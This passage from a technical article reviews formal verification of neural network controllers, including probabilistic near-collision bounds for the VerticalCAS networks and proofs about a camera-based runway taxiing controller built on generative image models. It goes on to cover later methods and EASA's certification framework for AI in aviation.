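| Landing or action spread above 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

Every row uses the same networks, so the improvement comes entirely from finer analysis. A bound of 1.0 gives no information, since no probability can exceed 1. Splitting on the action spread took four times as long and lowered the bound only slightly, possibly because adaptive verification had already removed most of the policy error. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have needed 236 million cells, about 20 times as many as the finest analysis in the table.

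On the full problem, with all four inputs free, the program ran for about 10 days on nine processor cores. The highest bound at 40 seconds was 0.0605, for a cell in which both aircraft are descending fast. The intruder starts about 660 feet below the own aircraft and descends at about 78 feet per second, while the own aircraft descends at almost 100. If neither changed its vertical rate, the own aircraft would pass through the intruder's altitude after about 30 seconds. When both aircraft start in level flight, the highest bound is 0.0473. Katz and colleagues thought more computing power would probably lower these bounds further.

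They compared the bounds with two estimates that carry no guarantee. One applied the same probability model to the lookup table that the networks replace, with interpolation between its entries. The other used 1,000 random simulations of the networks from each of several starting points. All three methods showed high risk in similar places, and the bound stayed close to both estimates as the time to loss of separation varied. If the true probability were 4 percent, an estimate from 1,000 simulations would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Still, the agreement suggests that the bound is not very loose. It also suggests that most of the risk comes from the behaviour assumed for the pilot and the intruder, because the original table has a similar risk under the same assumptions.

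Early in the project, the analysis also exposed an error in the bounds used to generate the network's policy. Katz and colleagues thought they might otherwise have missed it.

### What 0.0605 means

The 6 percent figure is an upper limit on the probability of a near collision in encounters that have already reached the worst starting state, 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, not across all flights. Few flights reach that state. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe two earlier layers of protection: the design of airspace and flight plans, and then air traffic control or the pilots' own lookout. They put the rate of actual mid-air collisions for jet transport aircraft at about one per 650 million flight hours.

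Engineers measure how much the system helps by comparing the risk with and without it, and 0.0605 is not such a comparison. Simulation studies estimate that TCAS, the system airliners carry today, reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when one of the two aircraft has it.

The figure depends most on the model of how the aircraft behave. Every second, the intruder accelerates upwards at g/8, accelerates downwards at g/8 or keeps its vertical rate, each with a probability of one third. The pilot responds one second late. After an advisory to climb, the own aircraft accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 0.5, upwards at g/2 with probability 0.3, and downwards at g/3 with probability 0.2.

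This response model assumes a poor pilot, who goes the wrong way one second in five, and Katz and colleagues describe it as conservative. But it draws each second's acceleration independently of the previous one, which makes long runs of the same acceleration rare. A real pilot who misunderstood an advisory might go the wrong way for several seconds, but in the model the probability of five wrong seconds in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. An intruder accelerates downwards for ten seconds in a row only about once in 59,000 cases. If real mistakes and manoeuvres last longer than they do in the model, the true probability could exceed 0.0605 even though the calculation is correct.

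Katz and colleagues planned to test other response models. Engineers could also use ranges of probabilities. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses interval Markov decision processes, which give each transition a minimum and a maximum probability. For VerticalCAS, such a model could cover every rate of pilot error between, say, 10 and 30 percent, although the bound on collision probability would be higher.

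### Later guarantees for neural controllers

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) keep the yes-or-no question but remove the time limit in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They start from a control envelope, a set of permitted actions for each state that is already known to keep the system safe indefinitely, and verify that the network always chooses a permitted action. The verifier still checks only one moment at a time, but because the property is derived from the system's dynamics, satisfying it guarantees safety for all later time.

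Teuber and colleagues applied this to larger VerticalCAS networks, with six hidden layers of 45 units, and to intruders in level flight. Of the eight previous advisories other than "clear of conflict", they proved the networks safe after two, "do not climb" and "do not descend". After each of the other six, they found thousands of regions with counterexamples. In one encounter, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. These results do not contradict the bound of 0.0605, which concerns different networks and allows for some NMACs. The number of unsafe regions also does not show how often aircraft would enter them.

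Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, used the same logic for highway driving. They proved that a model of single-lane driving with varying reaction times and braking force stays free of collisions however long the trip lasts. They also found that the simulator supplied for the case study did not match its written specification, and they still found numerous counterexamples after trying to fix the mismatches.

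Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, call research on probabilities "scarce" and describe the method of Katz and colleagues as specialized to a case study in flight control. Their method gives both a lower and an upper bound on the probability of failure, so a user can tell whether a high upper bound reflects real risk or only a coarse analysis. For one network that stacks four blocks, it took 33 seconds to show that this probability lies between 0.25 and 0.27. It finished 16 of 32 test problems within limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, and on several of the others it could only place the probability between 0.1 and 1. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 units, and every state variable was a whole number, so the method does not yet apply to continuous quantities such as altitude.

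*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds a different probability for the ACAS Xu networks, the chance that a randomly drawn input violates a property. Its bounds are mostly tighter than those of an earlier tool, ProbStar, and its running times are comparable. But it considers a single moment in time and uses a hand-written property, so the original objection of Katz and colleagues still applies.

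Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, correct a network's errors instead of bounding their consequences. They run the network at every grid point of the original lookup table and store the table's advisory wherever the two disagree. In use, the system checks this store first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The VerticalCAS networks agreed with the table at 97.77 percent of points on average, and the combined system takes up 223 MiB. Its advice matches the table at every grid point by construction, but the check does not cover states between grid points. Matching the table also does not show how safe the table is, whereas the method of Katz and colleagues addresses the collision risk directly.

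Both approaches would have to handle many more states in a fielded system. Christensen and colleagues note that VerticalCAS limits vertical rates to 6,000 feet per minute, while the standard for ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, goes up to 10,000. They estimate that, at a similar grid spacing, each part of the full ACAS Xa table would have about 130 million states, compared with 4 million in VerticalCAS.

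## Verifying a camera-based controller, and what the proof says about the real world

Engineers can give a sensible range for each of the four numbers that a VerticalCAS network takes as input. A network that steers by camera takes pixels instead, and its designers cannot easily specify which combinations of pixel values it will receive. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer addressed this problem for a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing along a runway at 5 meters per second.

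The controller has two parts. A neural network receives an image from a camera on the right wing, which software has shrunk to 8 × 16 grey pixels. From it the network estimates the crosstrack position p (the sideways distance from the centerline, in meters) and the heading error θ (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's, in degrees). A fixed formula then sets the steering angle:

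φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

If the aircraft is 5 meters to one side of the centerline and parallel to it, and the network estimates both values correctly, the controller steers 3.7 degrees back towards the center. The front and back wheels are 5 meters apart, so at this speed the aircraft turns by about 3.7 degrees per second.

### Which images count as runway images

Verifying this controller requires defining the input set X, which should contain every image the camera could produce on the runway. With 256 grey levels, 128 pixels can form about 10³⁰⁸ images, and nearly all of them look like static. The runway images are a tiny fraction of these, and nobody knows how to describe them as limits on pixel values.

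Most researchers had avoided the problem by taking one image and allowing small changes to each pixel. An earlier study of the taxi problem used this approach to find sequences of disturbances that steered the aircraft off the runway. But Katz and colleagues point out that pixel noise does not represent skid marks on the pavement or changes in lighting.

Another option is to calculate the image from the geometry of the scene. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) build a map from states to images this way, with bounds that existing verification tools can use. But Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) say in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* that geometric camera models do not suit complex scenes.

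### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues trained a second neural network to imitate the camera. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator that makes images and a discriminator that distinguishes them from real ones are trained against each other. The generator has four inputs: p, θ and two latent variables, which are numbers with no fixed meaning that let it make different images of the same state. The latent variables are meant to capture differences such as whether a dash of the centerline is visible, which depends on how far along the runway the aircraft is.

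Feeding the generator's images into the controller makes a single network that turns four numbers into a steering angle. X becomes the set of all images the generator can make, and a simple range for each of the four inputs is enough to define it. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Collect 10,000 images from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, at random positions up to 11 meters from the centerline and headings up to 30 degrees off. All come from one 200-meter stretch of one runway.
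2. Train a convolutional generator on them, then train a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 units to reproduce its images. Most verifiers could not handle the convolutional version.
3. Divide the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimeters by half a degree.
4. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angles over all its states and all latent values, using an early form of ZoPE.
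5. Combine these angles with the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could enter next.

In the second step, the researchers also tried training the small network directly against the discriminator. It learned to make only images taken between the centerline dashes. This failure, known as mode collapse, would have left many ordinary views out of the proof.

The analysis lets the latent variables take any value at every moment, so it includes impossible sequences in which a dash appears and disappears at random. Including these sequences can make the result too pessimistic but not unsafe.

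### What the analysis proved

The first property is that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 meters from the centerline. Katz and colleagues used the same backward calculation as for VerticalCAS, but without probabilities. It proves a cell safe if no sequence of possible moves leads from it to a cell off the runway. They proved the property for starting positions across the runway's full width, provided the heading error is reasonably small.

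They call the remaining cells "inconclusive", because overapproximation may be the only reason the proof failed. Some of these cells are certainly dangerous. An aircraft 9 meters from the centerline and pointing 30 degrees outwards moves sideways at 2.5 meters per second, so it crosses the edge in about half a second. Even with perfect estimates of p and θ, the controller could turn it by only about 9 degrees in that time.

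The second property is that the controller brings the aircraft towards the center. The analysis started with every position on the runway and every heading within 10 degrees of straight. The set of reachable cells shrank for 16 seconds and then stopped changing, leaving a small region near the centerline with small heading errors. Once the set stops changing, no move leads out of it, so the result also covers all later times.

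Both results concern generated images. Katz and colleagues write that their guarantees are "only as strong as the expressiveness of the generative model".

### Measuring what the generator covers

To test the generator, Katz and colleagues searched for the latent values that bring its output closest to each training image. This is an optimization problem over a network, so a verifier can solve it exactly. They used Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel changed from black to white, or that all 128 pixels changed by about 9 percent of that range. Recall is the share of training images within a chosen distance of a generated image.

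The chosen generator had much better recall than the one with mode collapse. Its worst match was an image near the edge of the state space, with the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

After looking at their first verification results, the researchers also narrowed the generator's latent input range from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often made images with visible artifacts near the ends of the original range. This removes 36 percent of the possible latent pairs from the proof. Recall hardly changed, which suggests that few training images needed latent values outside the new range.

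Even with good recall, the proof does not strictly cover the training images, because the distance from a training image to the nearest generated one is rarely zero. A small difference in pixels can also cause a large difference in steering, which is how adversarial attacks work. The slower version of ZoPE, which allows noise between two networks, would extend a proof to every image within some distance of a generated one.

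A larger gap is that recall compares the generator only with images the researchers collected. If no training image shows snow, low sun or a truck on the runway, the generator could have perfect recall without producing such an image. Katz and colleagues assume their data represent what the camera will see, and leave other weather and times of day to future work.

### Tighter proofs about generated images

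Cai and colleagues kept the generator and improved the analysis. The earlier method overestimates the reachable set in two ways. First, it computes one range of steering angles for a whole cell and ignores which state leads to which angle. States with a larger heading error usually get a stronger correction, but the method combines the largest heading error with the weakest correction in the cell. Second, it rounds the result up to whole cells after every step, and the extra area grows with each step.

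Their method tracks how the steering depends on the state, and it analyzes two control steps together before rounding. From one example cell, the aircraft could reach 55 cells in two steps under the old method and 25 under the new one. In the full analysis, the reachable set settled at 661 cells with the old method, 175 percent more than the 240 with the new one. The old method took 22 seconds to settle in this rerun (Katz and colleagues reported 16), and the new one took 26.

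Cai and colleagues also tested a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle, using 32 × 32 images and a grid of 10,000 cells for distance and speed. Analyzing one step at a time proved no cells safe, even for a slow car far from the obstacle. The car moves so little in a twentieth of a second that rounding always adds the next closer cell to the set of cells the car might reach, and after enough steps that set reaches the obstacle. Analyzing three steps together proved 2,669 cells safe but left 3,868 undecided. When the researchers halved the control rate, simulations found slightly more unsafe cells, but the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7 to 7.4 percent because the analysis had fewer steps over which to accumulate error.

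Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have since decided every cell of the original version. They searched for failures by simulation, then combined several forward analyses with one that works backwards from a collision.

| Image source | Analysis | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
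| Grayscale GAN | Three steps together | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grayscale GAN | Combined forward and backward | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Color world model | Combined forward and backward | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The complete result took 1,043 hours of GPU time, almost all of it on cells that the earlier method had left undecided. But the result relies on poor images. On a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match, the grayscale GAN scored only 0.449 against simulator images not used in training. Akinwande and colleagues observe that it gets the average brightness right but loses the scene's structure.

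The last row of the table gives results for their replacement for the GAN, which they call a stochastic world model. Its latent variables stand for physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range, so a user can tell which conditions a proof covers. The color version scored 0.823 for similarity, compared with 0.489 for a color GAN more than a hundred times its size. On the taxi images, a world model scored 0.904, compared with 0.849 for the generator of Katz and colleagues, which is about the same size. The program had not yet analyzed most of the undecided color cells.

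The new model still covers only the conditions its designers included, and all its training images came from simulators. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

### Bounding the gap between generated and real images

A proof about generated images can apply to the real camera under one further assumption. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that for every state and every environment, some generated image lies within a distance ε of the real one. They prove that if the controller is safe for all images within ε of a generated image, it is also safe with the real camera.

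Ma and colleagues sample 2,000 starting states instead of covering them all. They verify each one for all latent values, then subtract a margin for sampling error from the share that pass. At 95 percent confidence the margin is about 3 percentage points, so if all 2,000 passed, at least 97 percent of starting states would be safe.

The weak point is the assumption about ε. Ma and colleagues checked it on separate test images and found that the average error fell as they added latent variables. But the theorem requires a limit on the worst error in any environment, which an average over test images cannot provide. In one experiment they went beyond simulators, adapting a generator with 400 hand-labelled photographs from a miniature city and driving a small car through the city. Most of their images were only 8 × 16 pixels.

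Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, measure the error in the system's motion instead of in its images. They run the controller twice from the same starting state, once with the true images and once with generated ones, and record the largest difference between the two trajectories. They then use conformal prediction to calculate a limit on this difference for a new pair of runs from the differences in many earlier pairs. With 99 earlier pairs, for example, the new difference will be no larger than the 95th smallest with a probability of at least 95 percent. Enlarging the reachable set by this limit gives a statistical guarantee for the original system.

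They also train the image model so that the controller reacts to its images as it would to the true ones, which gives errors that matter for control more weight than other pixel errors. Even so, the guarantee can make most proofs fail. In CartPole, a standard pole-balancing exercise, the method proved 85 percent of the cells from which the controller actually succeeds without the correction, but only 13 percent with it. The limit was 0.093, or 5.3 degrees for an angle in radians. Because the pole had to end within 12 degrees of vertical, a proof needed the predicted angle to stay within 6.7 degrees. In MountainCar, another exercise, the share fell only from 96 to 94 percent.

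In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) avoid generated images because the validity of the models that produce them "remains in question". They measure how far the perception network's estimates are from the true state and set a separate statistical limit on the error for each region of states, since a camera may blur at high speed. They then use these limits in a standard reachability analysis. The approach would suit the taxi controller, whose network estimates position and heading.

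These statistical guarantees hold only if future runs resemble the recorded ones. Data from dry days gives no valid limit on the errors on a snowy runway. The worst-case guarantee of Ma and colleagues would cover snow only if ε were known to hold there.

### From a verified network to a certified aircraft

Even with a perfect generator, the proof would leave out much of the aircraft. The taxi model assumes a constant speed of 5 meters per second and leaves out wind, slippery pavement and steering delays. The proof also assumes that the camera is clean and correctly mounted and that the software crops and shrinks the images properly. The controller only steers, so neither property covers stopping for another vehicle or handing control back to a pilot.

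Aviation authorities therefore ask for evidence about the whole system. In a paper for an international meeting of regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says it expects developers to show that an AI-based system works safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. The evidence includes requirements, robustness testing, performance monitoring, and control over how data are collected and labelled, all linked to the aircraft's safety assessment. The taxi controller's developer would have to state which runways, weather and lighting the system is meant for, whereas the generator's training images define its conditions only implicitly.

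EASA is turning this framework into rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA wrote in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing its own guidance, which currently differs from EASA's.

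EASA sets objectives, but there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), so for now developers have to work out for themselves where formal verification fits. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concluded that formal methods can help meet several key objectives, including showing that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. The study used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. Maintenance staff use these estimates on the ground, so an error has less immediate consequences than a wrong steering command.

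Engineers can also check images while the system is running. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report with the company Daedalean on detecting other aircraft by camera, covers runtime monitoring and the detection of inputs unlike the training data. On a taxiing aircraft, such a monitor could warn the pilot of conditions that the generator never learned. But the monitor would have to recognize those conditions reliably, and the proof about the controller does not show that it can.
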